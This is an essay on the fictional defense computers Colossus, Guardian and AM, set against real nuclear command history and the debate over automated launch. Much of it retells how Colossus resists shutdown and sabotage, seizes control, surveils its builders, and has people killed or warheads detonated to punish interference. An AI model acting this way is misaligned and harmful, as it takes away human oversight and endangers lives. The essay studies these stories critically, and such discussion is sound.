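# Colossus, Guardian and AM: defense computers that join and seize control in fiction of the 1960s and 1970s

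## The novels, the film and the story, and the nuclear forces of their day

Colossus, Guardian and AM are fictional defense computers that governments build to prevent a nuclear war or to run one. In the stories, the computers of enemy states join to form a single machine, which takes power over the people who built it. The American Colossus and the Soviet Guardian first appeared in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, and then in the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. AM appears in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story by the American writer Harlan Ellison, published in a science fiction magazine in 1967.

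Colossus ends war and rules humanity, whereas AM kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Yet both plots depend on two assumptions that a reader may doubt: that a government would let a machine decide to fire nuclear weapons, and that machines built by rival states against each other would join forces. The missiles, warning radars and room-sized military computers all existed when Jones and Ellison wrote, so some of what now looks like period fantasy was close to equipment already in service.

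### Jones's novel

Dennis Feltham Jones was born in 1917 according to his publisher, Hachette Australia, or in 1918 according to other references. He served as a naval commander in the Second World War, lived in Cornwall and died in 1981. *Colossus* was his first novel. Rupert Hart-Davis published it in London in 1966, and Putnam followed with the American edition, released on January 12, 1967 according to Kirkus Reviews. The Kirkus reviewer called the novel's impact "stunning".

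The hero, Professor Charles Forbin, has built a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear arsenal of the United States of North America, an enlarged future America. The President gladly hands over control, but Forbin has misgivings. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to communicate with it. The two governments allow the link, then take fright and cut it, and the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. From then on, the joined machine gives the orders. It watches Forbin day and night through cameras and microphones, and it has Guardian's chief scientist killed. When engineers try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, it detects the sabotage and destroys Los Angeles. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it in time. He answers "Never!", and Jones ends the book with the word "Never?"

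It is unclear when the first novel is set. A passage in chapter 17 suggests the 1990s, because it implies that the Tunguska event, the great explosion over Siberia in 1908, happened about ninety years earlier. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger 2019) places the trilogy as a whole in the second half of the twenty-second century. A long gap between the books cannot explain the difference, since in Dellinger's own summary the second book opens only five years after the first. The date matters little to the plot, because Jones's two superpowers confront each other much as the real ones did in 1966.

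Jones continued the story in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), in which Forbin helps bring down the machine and then needs it back.

### The film

Universal Pictures made the film on a budget of $2 million. Joseph Sargent directed it, and James Bridges, who later wrote *The China Syndrome*, adapted the novel. The producer, Stanley Chase, wanted a relative unknown as Forbin and cast the German-born actor Hans Gudegast. Lew Wasserman, who ran the studio, told Gudegast that nobody with a German name would star in an American film, so he changed his name to Eric Braeden. Control Data Corporation, a large computer maker, saw a chance for publicity and lent the production equipment with a reported value of $4.8 million, more than twice the film's budget, along with technicians to maintain it. The cabinets and tape drives on screen are real commercial machines of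 the late 1960s, each with the company's name visible.

Bridges kept most of Jones's plot. Colossus goes into service, the President praises it as "the perfect defense system", and almost at once it announces that there is another system. The quarrel over the link is more destructive than in the novel in one respect. Colossus stops the Soviet missile headed for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Siberian oil field and the town beside it. After fusing with Guardian, the machine gains a voice and addresses humanity as World Control. It offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead", then sets off two warheads in their silos to punish an attempt to disarm them. It also plans a larger successor, on Crete in the film and on the Isle of Wight in the novel, and in both versions the inhabitants have to leave. Forbin's last word is again "Never!",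 but without the novel's question mark.

### Ellison's story

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" filled thirteen pages of the March 1967 issue of *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction*. Frederik Pohl, the editor, had commissioned it for a special issue by winners of the Hugo Award, which science fiction fans vote on each year. Ellison took the title from a caption that his friend William Rotsler had written for a cartoon of a rag doll. Ellison said in one account that he finished the story in a single night, and in another that it took him a year and a half. Pohl softened the language and took out the sexual references, which later editions put back.

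In the story, the Cold War turns into a third world war between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The war grows too large for people to manage, so each power builds an underground computer, called an Allied Mastercomputer or AM, to do it. The three become a single conscious machine that hates its makers. It kills all of humanity except four men and a woman, whom it makes almost immortal and torments for 109 years. The story follows them on a hundred-mile walk to ice caves in search of canned food, which they find but have no tool to open. Ted, the narrator, then realizes that although AM can prevent them from killing themselves, it cannot stop them from killing one another. He and the woman, Ellen, kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless thing that can never do anything like that again.

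### How readers and audiences received them

The story won the Hugo for best short story in 1968, became the title story of a collection of Ellison's work, and later appeared in a Library of America anthology. In 1995 Ellison helped adapt it into a computer game and recorded the voice of AM, a part he played again for BBC radio in 2002.

Jones's novel got respectable reviews. Alastair Bevan, reviewing it for the British magazine *SF Impulse* in February 1967, found the theme familiar but the book compulsively readable. The publisher still quotes the *New York Times* calling it a "horrifying instalment" of the contest between man and machine, though a line chosen by the publisher may not represent the whole review.

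The film failed at the box office. Universal first called it *Colossus*, then worried that audiences would expect a muscleman epic like *Hercules* and changed the title to *The Forbin Project*. It opened at one New York theater in the spring of 1970, with no publicity, and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, tried again in Los Angeles in August as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, and in October put it on 37 screens around New York, where it took $150,000. By the middle of October the trade paper *Variety* had counted $308,828 in total, about half of it from that one run. *Variety* tracked only some theaters, so the true figure was higher, but its count was far enough below the $2 million budget to show that the film had failed.

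Critics liked the film better than the public did. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* wrote that it was no *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about an accidental nuclear war, but was "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence". He recommended it to people who wanted to go to a movie and had nothing special in mind. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* called the script literate but thought the film lacked an effective ending. It received a nomination for the 1971 Hugo Award for best dramatic presentation. The film gained a cult reputation, and by 1980 *Cinefantastique*, a magazine for fans of fantastic cinema, had ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. The review site Rotten Tomatoes shows 88 percent approval, based on eight reviews. Universal and Ron Howard's company, Imagine Entertainment, planned a remake, attached Will Smith to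 it in 2010, went through several writers and seem to have given up.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film as neat and well made, and its subtext as "the usual one", that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to give up our autonomy to machines. That seems right about the film's sympathies, but it overlooks how much of the argument Bridges gives to the other side. By the end, Colossus has done what its builders promised and there is no war.

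Recent progress in AI has sent writers back to the film. *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic ‘70s Thriller*, by Mark Hill, marked its anniversary. (Hill gives it as the forty-fifth, but he mentions ChatGPT, so he must mean the fifty-fifth, in 2025.) He begins with a maxim, circulated online as IBM training material from 1979, that a computer cannot be held accountable and so should never make a management decision. He thinks software that helps select people for deportation or targets for air strikes lets the people who act on its output disown the result. That is a real worry, but it differs from the film's, because Colossus soon issues orders in its own name and enforces them, so nobody can use it to avoid responsibility for long. Hill's complaint best fits the opening scenes, where the President and his advisers are pleased to have removed human emotion and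 error from defense decisions.

Keith Roysdon wrote CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The resignation led Roysdon to watch the film again, and he noticed a shot lasting a few seconds. As a crowd gathers to hear the machine announce its plans for mankind, a boy wears a white T-shirt with the Colossus logo on it. Roysdon notes that somebody is making those shirts and that they are selling. Sargent's shot anticipates the worshippers of Colossus whom Jones put into his second novel four years later.

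### Thirty minutes

In the 1950s, a Soviet attack on the United States would have come by bomber, which needed many hours to cross the Arctic. By the mid-1960s, an intercontinental missile could travel between the two countries in about half an hour, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner.

Only minutes of that half hour were available for deciding whether to fire. The United States had built three giant radar stations, in Greenland, Alaska and the north of England, to watch for Soviet missiles. These radars could not detect a missile until it climbed above the horizon, so they gave about fifteen minutes of warning before the first warheads landed. Officers then had to confirm that the signal was real, reach the President and explain it to him. If he chose to fire before the attack arrived, the order had to reach the crews, who had to check it and carry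 it out. The warning equipment also produced false alarms in these years, which people had to recognize as false in the same short time.

The Minuteman missile, which the Air Force began to deploy in 1962, burned solid fuel and could leave its underground silo about a minute after its crew turned their keys. Once launched, even by mistake, it could not be called back as a bomber could, and it carried no device for destroying it in flight.

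By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in silos, and its stock of nuclear warheads peaked that year at a little over 31,000. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles but was building them fast. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, three months after the publication of Ellison's story, which includes a Chinese computer.

Both superpowers justified these forces by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. For deterrence to work, the enemy has to believe that retaliation will come even if his first strike kills the leaders who would order it or cuts the lines that would carry the order. The United States put missiles in silos and submarines so that some would survive, and from 1961 it kept a general in the air at all times, in an aircraft fitted out as a command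 post. In 1966 the officers who watched for an attack on North America moved into steel buildings inside Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado. Jones placed Colossus in the same mountain range, with no officers inside.

### What the computers of the 1960s did

Computers already had a large part in this. The largest system was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for the Air Force after the first Soviet atomic test. IBM built the computers, and the first center opened in 1958. By the early 1960s SAGE had more than twenty centers across the United States and one in Canada, most of them windowless concrete blocks. Each computer weighed about 250 tons and had some 50,000 vacuum tubes.

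Radar stations sent their readings to the nearest center over telephone lines. The computer combined the readings into a track for each aircraft, calculated its speed and heading, and compared the track with the flight plans pilots had filed. Once an officer had assigned a fighter to a target, the computer calculated where the two would meet and could send steering commands by radio directly to the fighter's autopilot. It also guided Bomarc, an antiaircraft missile whose later version carried a nuclear warhead. Neighboring centers passed tracks to each other automatically so they could keep following an aircraft when it crossed a boundary. By 1966, then, military computers were already exchanging data without human involvement, though only with computers on their own side.

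The Air Force reserved the other decisions for people. The computer could flag a track that matched no flight plan, but an officer decided whether to treat the aircraft as hostile. Officers also chose the weapon and committed it, and in a crewed fighter the pilot could fire or hold fire. This is why the system was called "semi-automatic." The computer did the arithmetic because no roomful of people could have done it in time.

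SAGE's designers built it to defend against bombers. By the time the network was complete, the gravest threat was missiles, and its interceptors were useless against them. SAGE never had the job that Jones invents for Colossus, which is to detect a missile attack and respond to it without human help.

### The terms of nuclear command

Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, for the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The term is more recent than the novels, but the system already existed. In the 1960s it ran from the radars in Greenland, through Cheyenne Mountain and the President, to two officers in an underground capsule, each with a key.

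Launch authority is the power to decide to fire nuclear weapons. In the United States, the President holds it. The missile crews had the means to launch but not the right to decide, and the radar operators had neither. A state can automate much of NC3 without changing who holds launch authority. A computer can pick out a missile from radar noise, or carry an order to a silo faster than a telephone call could, without deciding whether to fire.

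A system has a human in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person decides. In SAGE, an officer made the decision to commit a weapon. The term does not imply that the person can decide well. Someone with four minutes, a single screen and no independent way to check what it shows is still in the loop.

Jones's President gives Colossus control of the whole process from detection to launch. It reads the sensors, interprets the data, holds launch authority and fires the missiles, and no step requires a human. The handover is also irrevocable, because the builders have sealed the machine in a mountain with its own reactor and cannot switch it off once it is running. Ellison is much vaguer. His governments build their computers in the middle of a war because it has become too big for their staffs to manage, and no scene shows anyone formally surrendering the power to fire.

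## The case for giving a machine launch authority

### The President's argument

In both the novel and the film, the President tells the world about Colossus after the machine has taken charge. Bridges kept parts of the speech from Jones's novel almost word for word. In the transcript by Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), the film's President begins with human weakness, saying that everyone makes mistakes, "but that is just what man can no longer afford".

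The President trusts Colossus partly because it can absorb more information than any human being. Sci-fi interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) records his claim that its decisions are "superior to any we humans can make". Its lack of emotion matters even more to him. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes the matching line from the novel: "It shows no fear, no hate, no envy." The President adds that it cannot act in a fit of temper, and cannot act at all while there is no threat. In the film, Forbin then assures viewers that no human being can touch it. Later, the President reminds the project staff that Truman said the buck stopped with him, and announces that Colossus will now take that buck.

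The speech only half states the best part of the argument. A leader may fire too early out of fear, or fire out of anger when he should talk. An enemy can bribe or blackmail him, or kill him in a surprise attack before he gives the order. None of this could happen to a sealed machine that never sleeps. An enemy would therefore know that any attack would lead to his own country's destruction, so he would not attack, and the machine, which fires only in response to an attack, would never fire. If this is right, the arrangement that looks most dangerous is the least likely to kill anybody, and the country can spend less on its armed forces and more on its people.

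### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

Strategists had been working on the same problem for a decade before Jones published. When people decide whether to retaliate, deterrence has a weakness, because firing back saves nobody once the enemy's missiles have landed. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, made this point in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). Kahn wrote that if the President's anger cools for long enough, he will see that revenge cannot undo the damage and may make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. An enemy who expects the President to reason this way may risk an attack.

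The economist Thomas Schelling gave a general answer to problems of this kind in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man says he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can therefore believe his refusal, and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

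If a machine had launch authority, a leader could not choose to hold back after an attack. An attacker would be counting on the leader having that choice.

Schelling argued that the tactic works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other side sees it. Otherwise, the person making it gives up his flexibility for nothing. The tactic is also dangerous when both sides can use it. If a buyer and a seller bargain by letter, and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives, they end up committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Nuclear powers that committed themselves to incompatible positions in this way could end up at war.

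In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel and a device that, if triggered, would certainly start a total war. Its owner sets it running, tells the Russians the exact chance that it will go off on any given day, and shows them that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. He doesn't have to threaten to start a war deliberately, a threat nobody would believe. Schelling added in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic it is, because the enemy then has less reason to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve.

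The box is meant to force an enemy to do something, such as withdraw an army, and it has to run while he decides, so Schelling wanted the daily risk to be small. Ordinary deterrence asks the enemy only to refrain from attacking, and a threat of certain destruction does no harm as long as he complies. Colossus is supposed to be an ordinary deterrent. But if it can mistake a false alarm for an attack, then, like the box, it creates a continuing risk of destruction, even if the enemy never attacks.

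Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, finds a further advantage in Schelling's box. When the danger comes from a mechanism outside both leaders' control, backing down looks less like losing a contest of wills, so it does less damage to a leader's reputation. Johnson nevertheless opposes automated launch, and he cites research on the psychology of revenge that weakens the President's argument. People retaliate out of anger even when they gain nothing by it, and their enemies know this. If so, the anger that the President is so glad to remove already made human deterrence more believable than it would be if leaders were purely rational, and the machine adds less to it.

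### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn took the logic of automatic retaliation to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer that read hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Barring coding errors, which he called an important technical consideration, this seemed to Kahn the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

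Kahn then imagined a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would have extensive information about world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code listing every Soviet act that would cause the machine to destroy the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have a Doomsday Machine. Jones's plot starts similarly, with an American machine that monitors the whole world and a Soviet machine that enters service almost at once.

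Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on the first few of these, and Kahn granted that it "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work". He rejected it because it is not controllable enough. Any deterrent may fail, and a failure of this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He thought that giving the trigger to people instead of a computer would not make the machine acceptable, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He believed most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or concede almost to the point of surrender.

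Colossus is less extreme than this, since it aims ordinary missiles at an enemy and can choose which to fire. It is closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, which guarantees only that each side destroys the other. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, but he worried about it more because some people no longer found it bizarre. He remarked that its main advantage was that policy-makers would rather be killed by the other side than by their own equipment.

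Kahn had once hesitated to discuss the Doomsday Machine because he feared some colonel would issue a formal requirement for one. He was surprised when his audiences were unanimously disgusted by the idea. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND colleague who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or would build one.

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have the machine. An insane American general sends his bombers to attack, and the Soviet ambassador then reveals that any nuclear strike on his country will set off a device that nobody can switch off. The Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the President's adviser, points out that a secret Doomsday Machine deters nobody, a joke based on Schelling's condition about visibility. Jones's President meets that condition by broadcasting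 to the world, but he has no answer to an attack like the one in Kubrick's film, ordered by a madman whom no threat could have deterred.

### A worked example

Wohlstetter also cites a question from Kahn's book, which asked whether people would prefer a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war, or one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second. Whether they were right depends on how the two risks compare.

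War can start in two ways in this example: the enemy attacks deliberately, or someone mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires. The yearly risk of war is then roughly

chance of deliberate attack + (false alarms per year × chance of firing at each one).

Suppose that while people hold launch authority, the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 percent a year, because the enemy has some hope that the leaders will be killed or lose their nerve. Suppose also that two serious false alarms occur each year, and that people would mistakenly launch in response to one in a thousand of them. If a machine held launch authority instead, and the certainty of retaliation cut the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.2 percent a year, the overall risk of war would depend on how often the machine mistook a false alarm for a real attack.

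| Who holds launch authority (all numbers invented) | Deliberate attack | War by false alarm | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, wrong once in 1,000 false alarms | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Machine, wrong once in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Machine, wrong once in 200 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Machine, wrong once in 100 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

A machine as reliable as the people it replaces cuts the yearly risk of war by two thirds, to 0.4 percent. One that errs five times as often leaves the risk unchanged, because the deliberate attacks it prevents offset its extra errors. One that errs ten times as often nearly doubles the risk, to 2.2 percent a year. Over fifty years, the chance of war is about 18 percent with the first machine and about 67 percent with the third.

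The President's claim that Colossus cannot act without a threat amounts to assuming that it never makes an error. On that assumption he is right, and automation lowers the risk if it has any deterrent effect.

Other changes to the numbers weaken the case. If the chance of deliberate attack is only 0.1 percent to begin with, perhaps because submarines at sea already make retaliation nearly certain, the machine has little left to prevent and would have to err less than about once in 670 false alarms, even if it deterred every attack. If there are ten false alarms a year instead of two and the other original numbers stay the same, the break-even error rate falls from one in 200 to about one in 560.

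The example also assumes that the machine makes an attack less likely, which Kahn gives some reason to doubt. He warned that a force that looks "trigger-happy" or prone to accidents may frighten an enemy into striking first to end his anxiety. An enemy who believes the machine might launch by mistake has a new motive to destroy it.

Nobody could easily measure the machine's error rate in advance, either. To be 95 percent confident that it errs less than once in 200 false alarms, its builders would need to see it handle about 600 in a row without a mistake. At two false alarms a year, that would take 300 years. They could run simulations instead, but only of the false alarms they had thought of.

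### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, revived the argument on *War on the Rocks*, a defense policy website. Lowther had designed Air Force courses on nuclear command, and McGiffin was a retired Air Force colonel. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) started from what they called attack-time compression. Missiles had already cut the warning of an attack from hours to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with almost no warning. The President could run out of time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order.

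They saw three conventional options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, though many Americans would die and the country might lose its leaders. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated that an attack was imminent. Or it could station fast weapons near its adversaries' borders, putting them under the same pressure and giving them a reason to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The President would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect the attack, select the matching response and direct it. They noted that this went further than Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet system known as the Dead Hand, because the American system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

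They praised artificial intelligence for weighing options "in a thoroughly unemotional manner", much as Jones's President had praised Colossus. But they were more candid than he was about the difficulties. They wrote that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice nuclear war that way. They also insisted that they were more concerned about the shrinking decision time than about which of the four options the country chose.

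The replies were mostly hostile. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. The most detailed reply came from Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, who denied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the threat had changed much. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, he added, and American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate whatever happened to the bases on land.

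O'Brien also thought a crisis was the worst possible setting for an automated decision, because an adversary would feed false data to American sensors beforehand and destroy many of them once fighting began. A Go program always has the true position of the stones, but no one could be sure that the data reaching a command system under attack was real. He wanted artificial intelligence to help analysts sort information and people to make the decision. To keep them able to do so, he suggested mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed orders aboard submarines, like Britain's letters of last resort, which tell commanders what to do if the government is gone. This is his best point, because if sealed orders and surviving submarines can make retaliation nearly certain, a country can have most of the deterrence without the machine's errors.

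Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had condemned a straw man version of the proposal as heresy. He wrote that skeptics demanded perfection from a machine, although people make mistakes because of stress and groupthink, and layers of safeguards have compensated for those mistakes. He was right that the fair comparison is between the machine's error rate and people's, but he gave no estimate of either.

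Lowther and McGiffin described the proposal in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). In peacetime, a newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the chosen response. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest choice and authorize the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary so. They ruled out any general artificial intelligence. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

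They believed this avoided giving decision-making authority to artificial intelligence, but that is only partly true. The president would have chosen the response, but in automatic mode the system would still decide whether an attack was under way, which is the judgment that goes wrong in a false alarm. Agreement among algorithms helps a great deal if they fail independently. Three algorithms that are each wrong once in 20 false alarms would all be wrong only once in 8,000. If they rely on the same misleading sensor data, however, they may all fail at once. The president would also switch to automatic during a crisis, when an ambiguous signal is most likely to look like an attack.

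According to another article on War on the Rocks, a state could use an automated launch system not only for defense but also to help it change the status quo by threats, which is how Schelling's black box was supposed to work.

The biggest difference between this proposal and Colossus is that a president who can turn automatic mode on can presumably turn it off again. This makes the system safer than a machine sealed in a mountain. By Schelling's reasoning, it also makes the threat weaker, since an enemy can hope to frighten or persuade the president into turning it off. A president who wanted the certainty that Jones's President promises would have to give up the ability to turn automatic mode off.

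## The case that a handover without a way back is the fatal error

Before he goes on the air on the first day, Jones's President gives Colossus launch authority that nobody can take back, including him and Forbin. On one reading of the novel and the film, everything else follows from this mistake. A machine as complicated as Colossus is bound to contain errors its builders missed, and so are the instructions they give it. If they can stop the machine, they can find and correct an error after it has done some damage, but otherwise the first serious error is permanent. Colossus may well be wiser than people and better at deterrence, but nobody could be sure of that on the day of the handover, and nobody could act on what they learned afterward.

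### How Colossus is built

The film opens with Forbin alone inside the machine, walking through its vast halls. He starts it with a hand-held device and, according to Frame Rated's *Colossus*, closes a bomb-proof hatch that seals it off for good. The last switch he flips is labeled "Danger Radiation", according to Steve Anderson's *Colossus*, and from then on a radioactive moat surrounds the machine. On television he calls it "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". The builders meant each of these protections to stop an enemy, but each also works against the builders themselves.

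| Feature in the film | Purpose | Effect on the makers |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain and bomb-proof hatch | Survive a missile strike | Engineers cannot reach the hardware |
| Radioactive moat | Kill or deter saboteurs | Nobody can walk in, whatever pass they carry |
| Its own reactor | Keep running if the power grid fails | Nobody can cut the power |
| Automatic backups | Survive the loss of a part | Breaking one part achieves little |
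| Over 100,000 sensors and communication devices | Detect an attack early | Secret planning becomes very hard |
| Direct control of the missiles | Retaliate even if the leaders are dead | Colossus can punish anyone who interferes |

On the first evening, an infrared satellite loses power and Colossus switches to a backup system without losing any data. Forbin's staff pass this on at the party as good news.

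In the film, Forbin's team sealed Colossus against attackers without keeping a way in for themselves. The novel's Colossus is just as closed. Kirkus Reviews noted in 1967 that once it starts, nobody can touch it, "let alone turn it off".

People in the film still have two ways to resist Colossus. They can type to it at a terminal, and it still needs them to service its missiles. Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the interfaces in science fiction films, points out in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* that the machine can launch the missiles but cannot aim them. After the governments restore the link under fire, Forbin and his colleagues try both ways, but they first need to find somewhere to talk.

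### The designers' secret meeting

In the film, Forbin flies to Rome to meet Dr. Kuprin, who designed Guardian. Colossus monitors radio, telephone and satellite traffic worldwide, so the two men talk in the open air, where they expect it can't hear them. They are right, but Colossus notices that Forbin is missing and asks his staff where he is. They feel they have no choice but to tell it, and it orders him home. The machines consider Kuprin redundant, and Soviet agents kill him to prevent a missile strike on Moscow. Colossus then puts Forbin under surveillance 24 hours a day.

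The meeting achieves more in the novel, where Guardian's designer is called Academician Kupri. He and Forbin agree to disable both countries' warheads gradually during routine maintenance. Guardian later has Soviet agents execute and behead Kupri for "anti-machine activities", and the machines also order the deaths of other Guardian scientists.

Colossus has no hands, so people carry out all of these killings. David Pynadath's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a half-joking essay by an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Southern California, argues that the machine hardly needs its intelligence to make them do so. It could get the same results from one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." That rule explains the murder of Kuprin, but not how Colossus detects the later plots.

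### The feigned romance

Before the cameras go in, Forbin has a last unwatched meeting with his team. He proposes that Dr. Cleo Markham, a senior colleague who knows the machine as well as he does, pretend to be his mistress and carry messages to the others. The plan depends on Colossus accepting that people need to be alone for sex, something it can learn only from records.

Forbin lists ordinary human requirements for privacy, and Colossus turns them down until he reaches sex. It asks how many times a week he requires a woman. When he answers every night, Colossus corrects him: "Not 'want'... 'require'." It then grants him unwatched time in bed with Markham, on conditions that Anderson describes as a negotiation over how often they may meet and how much of the preliminaries the machine may watch.

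Forbin and Markham's pretended affair is the only plan that works. Colossus checks Forbin's wording carefully but never seems to question whether the affair is real. In the film, it soon becomes real. Colossus later punishes people for the plots the two discuss in bed, not for the deception itself. The novel uses the same ruse. In both versions, though, the private bedroom keeps only their conversations secret. Anyone who carries out a plot has to do so in a control room or a missile silo, and in the film Colossus has cameras and microphones in both.

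### The overload

Forbin does not expect this attempt to work. In the film he tells his colleagues that Colossus has grown too powerful to overload, and that sabotage is hopeless because they "have spent eleven thousand man years making the damned thing impenetrable". Before the governments first allowed the link, the machine's computing power had already increased about two hundredfold, so its builders no longer knew its limits.

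One of the programmers nevertheless suggests feeding it a doctored version of an ordinary test program during routine maintenance. The plan assumes that Colossus still has a limit low enough for a test program to reach, and that it will run whatever its own programmers give it without asking why. Both assumptions turn out to be wrong. Forbin is playing chess with Colossus when it tells him that it has found the attempt and judged it "a deliberate and premeditated act". It has sentenced the men who organized it to death, and they are being shot as it speaks. As Sci-Fi Film Fiesta recounts, it orders that the bodies stay in view for 24 hours before cremation. It also names the dead men's replacements.

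In the novel, the programming office's efforts to stop the machine are led by Blake, a fat mathematician with a cigar.

### The warheads

The most promising plan targets the computer's weapons rather than the computer itself. The film's President says that without them Colossus "is just a souped-up adding machine". Forbin suggests that whenever a missile comes up for servicing, technicians should replace the trigger in its warhead with a dummy that looks identical. The missile would still fly, but the warhead would not explode. The American and Soviet governments, which now share an enemy, agree to do this over three years. Forbin's team recognizes the difficulty of fooling a superior brain for three years while it gets smarter every day.

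Then Colossus seems to help them. It orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Colossus can't re-aim the missiles itself, so technicians will have to open every one, and they can fit the dummies at the same time. The President begins to think they will win.

However fast the technicians work, the plan has to succeed completely. Disarming most of the warheads achieves almost nothing, because a machine with ten left can still destroy ten cities. A single discovery also ruins the plan. The real United States had 1,054 silo missiles, so finishing in three years would have meant disarming about one a day. Even if Colossus had only one chance in a thousand of noticing each replacement, the chance of finishing all 1,054 unnoticed would be about 35 percent. Adding an equal number of Soviet missiles would lower it to about 12 percent.

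The film's Colossus watches the work and lets it continue. During its broadcast to the world, it announces that it has known all along. It then sets off two of the missiles in their silos, one in each country, killing thousands, "so that you will learn by experience that I do not tolerate interference". In the novel, it explodes a sabotaged warhead in an American silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, an attack that is not in the film.

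Forbin could have stopped Colossus the day before the handover by leaving the hatch open, but a few weeks later two governments working together cannot stop it without consequences they are unwilling to accept.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this danger in 1960, six years before Jones's novel came out. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which is also Forbin's field in the novel. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can't get out of hand because people built it. He pointed to a checkers program that had learned to beat its own programmer. People might eventually work out why such a machine acted as it did, he argued, but it might have finished long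 before then, too late for their criticism to control it.

He illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell to stop it. He also imagined a bottle factory run by a machine set only to maximize output. The owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a third example, a machine learns strategy from war games whose rules for winning differ from what the country wants. Such a machine might win on points and lose everything the country cares about, including its survival.

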